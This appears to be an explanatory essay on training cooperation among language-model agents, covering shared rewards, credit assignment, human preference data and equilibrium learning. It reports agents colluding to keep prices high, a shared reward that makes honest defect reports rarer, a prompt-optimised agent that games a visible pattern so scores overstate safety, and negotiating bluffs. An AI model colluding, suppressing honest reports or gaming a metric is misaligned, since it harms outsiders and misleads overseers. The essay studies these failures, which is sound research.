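Without an added rule, selection drove out GPT-4o, the one model that still cooperated fairly often. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated. Reputation did poorly because the models hardly used it to reward cooperation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record.

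Capable models cooperated without special training when they met the same partner again, but these strong results don't establish that such training is unnecessary. Tewolde and colleagues used games with a few fixed actions and left agents with specialised training for future work. They also didn't train an opponent to exploit the models, whereas Piche's team did this with GPT-OSS-120B.

Institutions need someone to observe what each agent did and enforce the payment, and the players need to know enough about one another's payoffs to set a suitable amount. This is realistic on a trading platform that handles the money, but harder when agents promise to share information honestly or put real effort into a joint project.

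Both approaches can also produce cooperation that harms outsiders. Two sellers who would each gain by undercutting the other are in a social dilemma, and a contract or a reciprocal strategy could help them keep prices high. Tewolde's team warn about such collusion. The agents' joint score would rise while their customers paid more.

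## Teams of models trained on a shared reward

Social dilemmas arise because each agent has its own payoff. When all the agents work for one client, a developer can remove the dilemma by giving every agent the same score for their joint product, so that no agent can gain at another's expense. The developer still has to work out which agents earned the score and make sure that agents also do useful work the score doesn't measure.

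### Two models, one score

GRPO compares several attempts by one model. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang et al., 2026) extends it to teams with a method called MAGRPO (multi-agent GRPO). The team attempts the same task several times. In each attempt, every agent writes its own part, and a program scores the combined result. The advantage of each attempt is its score minus the average score, which MAGRPO, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. If four attempts score 10, 6, 6 and 2, the average is 6 and the advantages are +4, 0, 0 and −4. Training applies the same advantage to every agent's own words, so each agent becomes more likely to write its part of the best attempt and less likely to write its part of the worst. The agents need one another's results only during training. Afterwards, each works from its own prompt.

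In the writing experiments, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and one in detail. They also expanded scientific abstracts into introductions, one writing the background and the other the methods and experiments. The score combined the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of linking words, with less credit for each additional linking word.

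On the summaries, the trained pair scored 94.5 out of 100. A single untrained model with 4 billion parameters scored 36.7, and untrained pairs scored between 21.7 and 23.2, whether they worked in parallel, in sequence or after a round of discussion. On the introductions, the trained pair had a smaller lead, scoring 93.1 against 87.7 for the best untrained pair. The trained pair learned to satisfy the formula, but these scores are weak evidence of better writing because the formula doesn't check whether a summary is accurate.

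The coding experiments used a more meaningful score. One 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. The pair earned points for including both functions, then for valid Python, then for passing tests, and finally for a main function that properly used the helper. Each level counted only if the pair had met the previous requirements. The researchers used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 problems, and their own CoopHumanEval, which contains problems that are easier to divide.

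| Models | Tests passed, HumanEval | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| The same model, trained alone | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Untrained pair, in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Untrained pair, in sequence | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| MAGRPO pair, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| MAGRPO pair, with error reports and further turns | 68.4% | 75.0% |

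Training clearly helped the pair, but it is less certain that a trained pair beats one larger trained model. With one turn each, the pair did worse than the single model on HumanEval but better on the problems chosen for teamwork. The pair did best when it received error reports, which the single model didn't get. The untrained pairs had only prompts to coordinate them, so comparing them with the trained pair shows that training helped, but not whether the shared reward in particular did.

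The agents developed several ways of dividing the work, none of which Liu and colleagues had specified. Sometimes the helper solved the core problem and the main function added a backup in case the helper failed. Other times the main function split the problem and called the helper for one part, which was more efficient but led to more errors.

### What one agent contributed

MAGRPO gives both agents the same advantage regardless of what each did. In the attempt that scored 10, the helper may have written a useless function that the main agent worked around, and training would still make that function more likely. Such errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, because useless functions also appear in low-scoring ones. With more agents, it takes more attempts for the errors to cancel out.

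A more direct form of credit assignment estimates what the team would have scored without the agent. Suppose the team scores 10, and would score 8 if a default replaced one agent, for instance an empty function in place of the helper's. That agent's contribution is 2. In general, if agent $i$ does $a_i$, the others do $a_{-i}$ and the default is $c_i$, the contribution is

$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i})$$

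The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so with the others' actions fixed, any change in its behaviour that raises $D_i$ raises the team's score by the same amount. The agent therefore still works towards the common goal. The subtraction also removes much of the variation in its reward that comes from having good or bad teammates.

These contributions don't have to add up to the team's score. If a program scores 10 with both functions and 0 when either is missing, each agent's contribution is 10. The choice of default matters too, since a helper function that looks indispensable compared with an empty function may add little compared with a mediocre one. The method needs at least one extra scoring run for each agent, and more if the teammates would have reacted to the replacement.

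### Rewarding influence on a teammate

When agents talk to each other, a message can be valuable because of what a teammate does next. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to discuss maths problems and questions about whether one statement follows from another. Each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and revises its own over further turns. A verifier model, trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, scores every answer.

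An agent's reward for an answer is a weighted average of that answer's score and the scores of all agents' later answers. The agents' rewards therefore overlap but aren't identical. With one turn left and equal weight on each turn, a wrong answer that scores 0.2 earns 0.55 if the answers after it average 0.9, while an answer that scores 0.6 earns 0.5 if the answers after it average 0.4. An agent gets credit for good answers that follow its own even if its teammates would have found them anyway.

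In groups of three untrained models, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 67.7% before discussion to 64.0% at the third turn. Models trained only on the logic questions also started at 67.7% but rose to 72.0%. The trained models did no better than untrained ones when they answered maths problems alone, which suggests that they had learned to use a discussion rather than simply learning more maths.

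Imitation didn't achieve this. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 discussions between untrained models, selected 1,280 of the best that ended in a correct answer, and trained a model to reproduce them. Its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points at both the second and third turns. Part of the reason may be that a transcript of a good discussion doesn't show which messages made it good. But the imitation set was a tenth the size of the one used for reinforcement learning, and the researchers accept that more examples might have helped.

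*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring an agent's own contribution. Its method, WaltzRL, trains two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy, the conversation agent, drafts a reply to the user, and the other, the feedback agent, decides whether the draft is unsafe or refuses a harmless request. If the feedback agent finds either fault, it sends advice and the conversation agent revises the reply.

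The conversation agent earns 1 for a reply that another model judges to be both safe and free of needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the change in that score:

$$R_{\text{improvement}} = R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}$$

The feedback agent's advice earns 1 if it repairs a bad draft, −1 if it spoils a good one, and 0 if it makes no difference. The agent receives this reward only if it also diagnosed the draft correctly. Without that condition, its diagnoses became less accurate during training.

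| System | Unsafe replies to attacks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained conversation agent alone | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Both agents, untrained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| WaltzRL, feedback rewarded for the revised reply's score | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| WaltzRL, only the feedback agent trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |

Rewarding the feedback agent for the revised reply's score, instead of its improvement over the draft, more than doubled the share of unsafe replies, although it slightly reduced needless refusals. Under that reward, the agent can earn the full reward for pointless advice on a good draft. With the improvement reward, the trained agent gave feedback on only 6.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 42.6% before training.

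### Effort that the team score doesn't show

An agent may also have to do extra work that mainly helps a teammate, such as checking a claim before passing it on. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in human teams as moral hazard. Workers will do too little if nobody can observe their effort and they bear its full burden but receive only a share of the benefit. MAGRPO's agents avoid this conflict because each receives the full team score and no penalty for its own effort. The conflict returns if a developer penalises each agent for the time or text it uses.

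*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies this tradeoff in a two-agent game. Each agent chooses from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its teammate can find out which one, by paying for a query and giving up the chance to earn points on its own task. The teammate can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents end up with their best safe option.

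In a simplified version of the game with a scripted partner, making a query deducts 0.10 points and means giving up another 0.35, while the team's success is worth 1 point in total. An agent that receives 40% of this reward loses 0.05 by making the query, although the team gains 0.55. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private interest, never making the query when its share was just below the break-even point and always making it when its share was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 made the query in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. This behaviour didn't carry over to the full game, where Fable 5 made only 26.7% of the possible queries with the same deduction.

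Malenfant then used GEPA, a program that has a model review its own games and scores and propose better prompts, without changing its weights. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while query use fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in these games always had the highest visible value, so the model had learned to pick the second-highest without querying.

This was efficient as long as the pattern held. When Malenfant removed the link between an option's visible value and whether it was unsafe, the team's success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option was unsafe, it fell to zero. With its original instructions, the same model succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these games, respectively. A developer who looked only at the team's score during optimisation would have thought cooperation had improved.

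The proposed remedy, CREDIT, uses the same subtraction as the 10 minus 8 example. It creates four versions of each game that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so the agents can't solve all four by relying on a visible pattern. It then replays each version with and without the query. The credit for querying is the smallest gain across the four versions after subtracting the cost, and it is zero if the query fails to help in even one version.

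With prompts chosen in this way, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 made every query and succeeded in every game under all three patterns. A smaller model, OLMo-7B, made 99% of the queries under the original pattern, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2% of games because they often failed to pass on or use the information. In the games with the reversed pattern, however, Opus kept paying for queries even though it would have done just as well without them. CREDIT has so far changed only prompts, and it needs a simulation in which the developer can alter the hidden facts and replay the game.

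### What laboratories disclose

Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, describes in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) how it trained a model to direct a team. An orchestrator divides a task among subagents that work in parallel. A correct final answer doesn't mean that every subagent did well, and a wrong one doesn't mean that they all failed. Moonshot avoided this credit assignment problem by training only the orchestrator. The subagents' weights stayed fixed, and the learning algorithm treated their output as information from outside, much like search results. The orchestrator's reward was

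$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

$r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the result of the whole task. The second term rewards starting subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. That bonus alone would encourage it to start subagents with nothing useful to do, so the third term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero during training, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

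Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt, counting only the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 reduces the count to 16, but adding subagents elsewhere doesn't change it. On broad searches, the team found items more accurately than a single agent (scoring 79.0% compared with 72.8%) and finished up to 4.5 times faster. In an outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer.

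*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no industrial case besides Moonshot's that openly reports training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, and it judged Moonshot's account too incomplete for others to reproduce the training. Moonshot used the same method for the later Kimi K2.6, which directs up to 300 subagents, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*.

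Anthropic has run a larger team but disclosed less about how its models learned to work together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted. The account covers the tools, prompts and roles, but not the training signal behind the model's teamwork. A proof checker could supply a shared reward because it accepts or rejects the team's joint work, but its use in this run doesn't show that Anthropic trained the model that way.

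In both systems, one agent hands out work and the others carry it out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with lasting peers that have their own goals. An orchestrator trained with fixed subagents gets practice only with partners it can treat as tools.

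### One client's goal

With a shared reward, the developer decides in advance whose gain counts by choosing one score for the joint product and training every agent to raise it. A single score is reasonable when two models are writing a program for the same user. But when agents represent parties with different interests, even training on the sum of their rewards can leave cooperative agents open to exploitation, as it did in Trust-and-Split.

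A shared reward accounts for effects on outsiders only if the developer includes them in the score. WaltzRL partly does this, because an unsafe reply gets no reward even if the user wanted it, but the judging model and its instructions determine which harms count. The coding score covers tests and teamwork, but not the finished program's possible effects on people.

Suppose three agents help to sell the van from the earlier example. One inspects it, one writes the advertisement and one negotiates, and all three receive the sale price as their reward. The inspector reports worn brakes, and the van sells for 8,600 euros instead of 9,400. Compared with a default inspector that reports nothing, this inspector contributes −800 euros, so training will make such reports rarer. More accurate credit assignment would only speed this up, because it would attribute the lower price to the honest report.

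## Human choices at each step of a group interaction

A team's score arrives at the end of an interaction, so someone has to work out which action led to it. A developer can avoid much of this work by asking a person to judge each decision as an agent makes it, because each judgement applies to one action by one agent. However, the person has to guess how everyone else will respond.

### Thirty events in a simulated town

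In July 2026, a research team introduced SimPref, an interface for collecting such judgements in a simulated town. The town's characters are generative agents, language models that imitate people by planning, retrieving memories, reflecting on them and choosing actions. Such agents can struggle to organise anything together. *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on eight kinds of event. The model did well on the basic versions but had trouble coordinating in the harder ones.

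SimPref has 30 events written for training and 10 for testing, each with four to eight agents. A host knows nearly everything about the event, while the other participants know only parts of it. Each agent has a goal describing its responsibility. To succeed, the agents have to invite one another, ask questions and pass on details, and a wrong detail can spread.

An annotator controls one agent at a time. The screen shows that agent's observations, current activity and goal, with a map of what everyone else is doing. When one of the agent's modules has to make a decision, the software offers three candidate outputs in random order. The annotator picks one or writes a better one.

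In one event, a character called Isabella has to host a coffee tasting in her café at 3 p.m. on 14 February. A hypothetical record from the day before might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | A neighbour who hasn't heard about the tasting enters the café |
| Module | Choice of Isabella's next action |
| Candidate A | Wipe the tables |
| Candidate B | Invite the neighbour to a tasting "sometime tomorrow" |
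| Candidate C | Invite the neighbour for 3 p.m. tomorrow and ask them to tell others |
| Annotator's choice | C |

This choice can yield two preference pairs, C over A and C over B, but no comparison between A and B. If the annotator had written a fourth option, it could have formed a pair with each of the three candidates.

The full dataset has about 57,000 annotations, an average of 1,900 per training event, but two of the modules supply more than 70% of the pairs. A limited number of annotators labeled the data after supervised practice. Their task was to judge whether a decision was competent, not whether it suited their own social taste. Only one person judged each decision, so agreement between annotators is unknown.

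### Imitation did most of the work

The team trained three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate the accepted outputs, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an output's probability since the start of this stage as its reward:

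$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training then fits these rewards to the annotators' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in reward model training. SimPref's developers set $\beta$ to 0.05. If training makes the accepted output ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the rewards differ by $0.05 \times \log 100$, or about 0.23. The formula predicts that an annotator would choose the accepted output 56% of the time. Training treats the recorded choice as 100% certain, so it keeps widening the gap between the two rewards.

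Two language models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2, scored the agents' conduct over whole simulations of the test events. Averaged over the three trained models, the scores were:

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and DPO | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right place | 1.78 | 2.28 | 2.50 | 3.12 |
| Being on time | 1.96 | 2.66 | 2.63 | 3.07 |
| Fulfilling the role | 2.25 | 2.83 | 2.88 | 3.25 |
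| Meeting the event's requirements | 2.07 | 2.80 | 2.81 | 3.41 |
| Quality of interaction | 2.01 | 2.53 | 2.61 | 3.09 |

DPO clearly helped agents get to the right place but added little on the other measures. The team also tried improving only the models' judgement of which memories were important. This changed the open-weight models' scores by at most 0.12 in either direction, so better memory retrieval alone wasn't enough.

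Training also changed how agents based on the 14-billion-parameter model spent their time over three simulated days. The share they spent coordinating events rose from 8% to 36%, and the share spent taking part in them rose from 2% to 13%. Misleading interactions fell from 8% to 2%. Before training, Isabella invited nobody to the tasting, another agent spread false details, and no one came. After training, she invited people, they told others, and most of the participants attended.

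The improvements are large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the human choices. A control model trained on randomly chosen candidates would have shown how much of the gain came from training on this kind of output at all. That control matters because most of the improvement came from imitation, and the stage that also used the rejected candidates added little.

### A model that plays the whole group

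Human annotation is slow, and a SimPref annotator must choose before seeing how the other agents react. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) addressed both problems in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* by having GPT-4o play entire groups. They wanted to train an agent that joins a group working on a puzzle and prompts its members to reconsider their assumptions, without giving them the answer.

One puzzle was the Wason card task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the group has to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. If the visible sides are U, 8, 3 and V, the right answer is to turn over U and 3, because only an odd number behind the U or a vowel behind the 3 would break the rule. In the other puzzle, the Weights Task, three people use a scale to work out the weights of five blocks.

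At each turn, GPT-4o identified a conflict or false assumption in the group's beliefs and wrote several interventions. It then wrote all the participants' responses to each one and scored every intervention from 1 to 10 for its effect on the group's progress towards a solution. The highest- and lowest-scoring interventions became a preference pair, and the conversation continued from the highest-scoring one.

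Fifteen turns in each of 400 card conversations produced 6,000 pairs. Replacing vowels with other vowels, odd numbers with other odd numbers, and even numbers with other even numbers increased the total to 68,618 but added no new arguments. The Weights Task supplied another 56,689 pairs.

It is uncertain how many of these scores reflect simulated reactions. An earlier paper, *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025), reports the same final number of card pairs and the same average scores, 8.03 for preferred interventions and 3.96 for rejected ones. But it describes a simpler procedure, in which GPT-4o read 15 lines of a recorded conversation, wrote a better and a worse intervention, and scored each. This procedure did not simulate the group's responses, and the prompt gave GPT-4o the correct answer. If the pairs are the same, their scores are only GPT-4o's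 predictions of how a group would react.

Scoring an intervention after simulating the participants' reaction can also go wrong. In one published example, the cards were 3, U, 8 and V, and the group had already settled on 3, U and 8. The agent asked whether odd numbers mattered as well as vowels, and the participants enthusiastically agreed to check the 3. The intervention received 10 out of 10, even though the group ended with the same three cards, which was still the wrong answer.

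To check the labels, two undergraduates compared 50 pairs of interventions from each task. They picked the intervention more likely to prompt reflection or advance the group's reasoning, without seeing the solution. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 between the students for the card task and 0.58 for the Weights Task. If both answers were equally common, they agreed on about 96% and 79% of pairs. This doesn't show that they agreed with GPT-4o, and they judged the interventions rather than what a group did afterwards.

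### Which training helped the group

Nath and colleagues used the data to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in six ways. Their preferred method, FAAF, uses a written description $\phi$ of the conflict in the group's beliefs. For each pair, it measures how far training has raised the preferred intervention's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. It does this once with the description in the prompt ($\Delta R$) and once without it ($\Delta R'$), and minimises

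$$\left(\frac{1}{2\beta} - (\Delta R + \Delta R')\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, training widens the combined gap only until it reaches 5. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), in the form tested here, uses only $\Delta R$. The researchers argue that the second term helps the model learn which conflicts matter as well as how to respond to them.

Each trained agent then joined 50 simulated groups per task for ten turns, with a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini playing each participant. In a second test, the participants were instructed to pretend to accept the agent's advice while keeping their original reasoning. The table gives the share of correct card solutions and the number of shared beliefs about the weights, adjusted for errors.

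| Training method | Cards, ordinary group | Cards, resistant group | Weights, ordinary group | Weights, resistant group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred interventions | 35.5% | 28.3% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Imitating whole conversations | 36.9% | 47.4% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 38.2% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
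| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 4.6 | 7.8 |

FAAF did best in three of the four tests. The fourth showed that an agent can help a group agree without helping it reach correct beliefs. DPO produced more shared beliefs about the weights even after the adjustment, but 16.6% of its groups' beliefs were wrong on average, compared with 7.1% for FAAF.

FAAF's lead of 7 to 10 percentage points over DPO on the card task could be chance. The reported standard errors are about one point, which seems to come from counting every turn as an independent trial. With 50 separate conversations, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. Participants' card answers improved during the discussion with each of the six agents, but the comparison had no groups without an agent, so some of that improvement might have happened anyway.

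Resistant groups sometimes scored higher than ordinary ones. Nath and colleagues suggest that repeating and rephrasing claims helped participants settle on shared beliefs. Alternatively, GPT-4o, which extracted the shared beliefs from the conversations, may have counted pretended agreement as real.

### When partners change the meaning of an action

The researchers' theoretical argument is that standard preference training ignores what partners do with a suggestion. Suppose the agent makes suggestion $a'$ with probability $\pi^I(a'\mid s)$ in situation $s$, and the group turns it into action $a$ with probability $\pi^C(a\mid s,a')$. The probability that the group takes action $a$ is then

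$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_{a'}\pi^I(a'\mid s)\,\pi^C(a\mid s,a')$$

For example, an agent might correctly suggest turning over an odd card, and the group might add it to a wrong even card instead of replacing that card. DPO's loss has no term for $\pi^C$, so it can't account for this unless the preference labels already do. This is a real weakness of training on isolated suggestions, but FAAF's loss has no such term either, so the weakness doesn't explain why FAAF did better.

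*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) trained the group members instead. Its method rewards progress on the task and penalises a member when its response to a suggestion differs from the one it would give if its prompt said the suggestion wouldn't help. This discourages members from accepting advice just because it sounds plausible. If the cards are U, S, 8 and 9 and someone proposes turning over the 8, a well-trained member should still choose U and 9. On average, groups trained this way reached more agreement than those trained with the comparison methods, even though agreement wasn't part of the reward.

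### Judging from one agent's side

Choices at each step give much more feedback per run than a rating of the finished interaction, which supplies only one judgement. They also avoid penalising good decisions for other agents' mistakes. If a false rumour ruins the coffee tasting, a low rating for the whole event would count against Isabella's clear invitation too, but the annotator's choice of that invitation would still make it more likely.

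The same separation can preserve a bad judgement. An annotator might choose candidate C because the neighbour seems likely to pass on the right time. If the neighbour then tells everyone 5 p.m., the preference for C stays in the data. SimPref lets annotators inspect the other agents, which should improve their guesses. But it could also lead them to prefer an action that makes sense only with information the agent doesn't have.

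Guessing is harder when interests conflict. An annotator controlling the seller's agent in the van sale might choose the bluff, just as a rater of single replies might. SimPref's drop in misleading interactions is weak evidence against this risk, because its events have a shared objective and a host who spreads the wrong time harms its own event.

Neither study's raters scored the result separately for each of the other participants. SimPref's annotators judged decisions against the controlled agent's goal, and the models that scored its simulations assessed punctuality, roles and the quality of interactions, not whether each guest got what they wanted. GPT-4o scored interventions for the group's progress, which is a reasonable substitute for separate scores in a puzzle where everyone wants the right answer, but would be a poor one in a negotiation, where the parties disagree about what counts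 as progress. SimPref's developers propose combining choices at each step with judgements of whole trajectories, which would at least let raters see what happened to everyone before they decide.

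## Learning each agent's goals from comparisons of whole interactions

A rater who compares two finished interactions doesn't have to guess how the other agents will react, and can judge separately how each agent fared. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate each agent's goals from such comparisons, then look for strategies that suit those goals. Their main theoretical result is that raters need to see records of agents playing well and also of what happens when one agent alone does something different.

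### One comparison, an answer for each agent

Each data item consists of two joint trajectories and, for every agent, a judgement of which one served that agent better. If the buyer in the van sale can pay 11,000 euros, the bluff succeeds. When that sale is compared with an honest one, the seller's judgement favours the bluff and the buyer's favours the honest request. Because the two judgements stay separate, nobody has to weigh one side's gain against the other's, as a rater would when choosing the better negotiation overall.

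Zhang's team assume that agent $i$ receives a hidden reward $r_i(s_h, a_h)$ at each step $h$, which depends on the situation $s_h$ and on everyone's actions $a_h$. The probability that trajectory $\tau$ served the agent better than $\tau'$ is the logistic function of the difference between its total rewards:

$$P(\tau \succ_i \tau') = \sigma\Big(\sum_h r_i(s_h,a_h) - \sum_h r_i(s'_h,a'_h)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

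This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an agent's total reward in place of a reply's score. Since only totals matter, the comparisons can't show which step earned the reward. For example, rewards of 1, 1 and 1 over three steps predict the same choices as rewards of 0, 0 and 3. In Overcooked, a kitchen game the researchers used as a test, a team scores by cooking a dish and then serving it. A reward for cooking and a reward for serving give nearly the same totals, so the comparisons barely distinguish them.

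### From answers to an equilibrium

The theoretical version of the method fits each agent's rewards by making the recorded answers as probable as possible. With limited data, a range of rewards remains plausible. For any proposed set of strategies $\pi$, the algorithm therefore makes a low estimate of what each agent earns and a high estimate of what it could earn by changing only its own strategy. It chooses the strategies for which the differences between these estimates add up to the least. The quantity it tries to minimise is the Nash gap,

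$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big(\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\Big)$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' strategies. The gap is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Researchers call this use of cautious estimates pessimism. It stops the algorithm from choosing a strategy merely because raters have never seen it fail.

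### Why equilibrium play is not enough

Suppose two players each choose A or B once. They earn 3 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. Two possible games differ only in what happens when the players choose differently:

| Choices | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both B | 2 each | 2 each |
| One A, one B | A earns 1, B earns 4 | A earns 4, B earns 1 |

If raters see only pairs in which both players chose A, every comparison is a tie in both games. But a player who switches to B gains 1 in Game 1 and loses 2 in Game 2.

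Adding pairs in which both players chose B doesn't help. Raters prefer "both A" to "both B" 73% of the time in either game, so the two games still produce the same data. In Game 1, however, B gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so "both B" is the only equilibrium. In Game 2, A always gives the higher payoff, so "both A" is the only equilibrium. An algorithm with identical data has to give the same answer for both games, and no answer is an equilibrium in both. This is true even though the data include each game's equilibrium, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't change it.

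Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of zero-sum games. For a single agent, data covering the best policy are sufficient, because a pessimistic algorithm can avoid choices the data don't cover. But in a game, whether a strategy covered by the data is an equilibrium depends on what an agent would gain by switching to another.

Testing whether "both A" is an equilibrium requires raters to see the first player choose B while the second stays with A, and the reverse. Judging on behalf of the player who switched, raters prefer the switch to "both A" 73% of the time in Game 1 and 12% in Game 2. Zhang's team prove that data covering an equilibrium and all one-sided deviations from it are enough to find an approximate equilibrium, so raters don't need to see both players switch at once.

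Leaving out even one deviation can make it impossible to identify the equilibrium from the data. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) gives an example in which two players have two actions each and the algorithm knows the exact payoffs of three of the four action combinations. The fourth payoff could be 0 or 1, and the equilibrium is in opposite corners of the payoff table in the two cases.

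In the van sale, for example, records of honest sellers meeting honest buyers can't show whether honesty is stable. Raters would also need negotiations in which the seller bluffs while the buyer behaves as usual, and others in which only the buyer misstates its limit.

### How much more data each agent adds

If each of $m$ agents has $k$ possible actions, there are $k^m$ combinations of actions but only $m(k-1)$ ways for a single agent to deviate from a given equilibrium. With ten actions each, two agents have 100 combinations and 18 deviations, while five agents have 100,000 combinations and 45 deviations. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the sum of the agents' options instead of the product. Longer interactions require more data, because it must also cover the situations that follow a deviation.

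In *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, Chen and Zhang (2026) point out that this requirement is circular, because a developer has to know the equilibrium to know which deviations to collect, but needs the data to find the equilibrium. They instead start from a known reference policy and require data on one-sided deviations from it. They penalise each agent for departing from the reference, much as the Diplomacy agents were penalised for departing from human play. Because the reference policy is known, the developer can check before training whether the data include the required deviations.

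Their guarantee weakens as agents are added. The error bound includes a factor of $e^{\eta m}$ for $m$ agents, where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. At $\eta = 1$, this factor is about 7 for two agents and 1,100 for seven. A stronger penalty reduces it but also keeps the agents closer to the reference, even if the reference is poor. The proofs cover single-step games with numerical rewards, and the extension to longer games remains open.

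Some research on language models uses the same vocabulary for a different problem, in which the "players" compete for a rater's preference and don't converse with each other. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) analyses a game in which the two players can stand for sources of rival replies to one prompt, and the payoff is the chance that one reply beats the other. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends this approach to more players and tests the model on instruction following and reasoning.

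### Experiments with simulated raters

The algorithm behind the theorem is too slow to use, so Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler one. A neural network learns a reward for each agent at each step, with a penalty for sudden jumps between neighbouring steps. A second network, $\pi_b$, learns to imitate the recorded behaviour. The agents then train together to maximise

$$\sum_h \Big(\sum_i \hat r_i(s_h,a_{h,i}) + \beta\log \pi_b(s_h,a_h)\Big)$$

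where $\hat r_i$ is the learned reward after rescaling. The second term discourages actions that are rare in the data. In Overcooked it was essential, with scores rising from 0 at $\beta = 0$ to 239 at $\beta = 10$.

This procedure adds the agents' rewards together, so it may not find an equilibrium. In Game 1, the sum is highest when both players choose A, although either player would gain by switching to B. The difference mattered little in the experiments because the learning agents shared a goal. In Spread, they cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents has a target that only the other knows. In Overcooked, two cooks work together. Tag has opposing sides, but the researchers fixed the prey's behaviour and trained only the predators.

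A program, not human raters, generated the preferences from the games' known scores, using the logistic formula with a multiplier of 5. At that setting, a trajectory one standard deviation better than the other is preferred in 99.3% of comparisons, and few human raters could be that consistent.

The researchers varied the mixture of recorded teams while keeping the amount of data the same. Higher scores are better:

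| Teams in the data | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| All expert | −29.0 | 3 |
| ¾ expert, ¼ random | −18.8 | 35 |
| ½ expert, ¼ expert with one weaker member, ¼ random | −18.8 | 222 |
| Equal parts of these three and all-weaker teams | −18.9 | 239 |

The increase from 35 to 222 in Overcooked fits the theory, since the added teams contain one-sided deviations. A second learning algorithm produced the same pattern. But the added teams also supplied medium-quality play, which could help a reward model whichever teams it came from. A mixture of expert teams, random teams and teams made up entirely of weaker agents would have distinguished the two explanations, but the experiments didn't include one.

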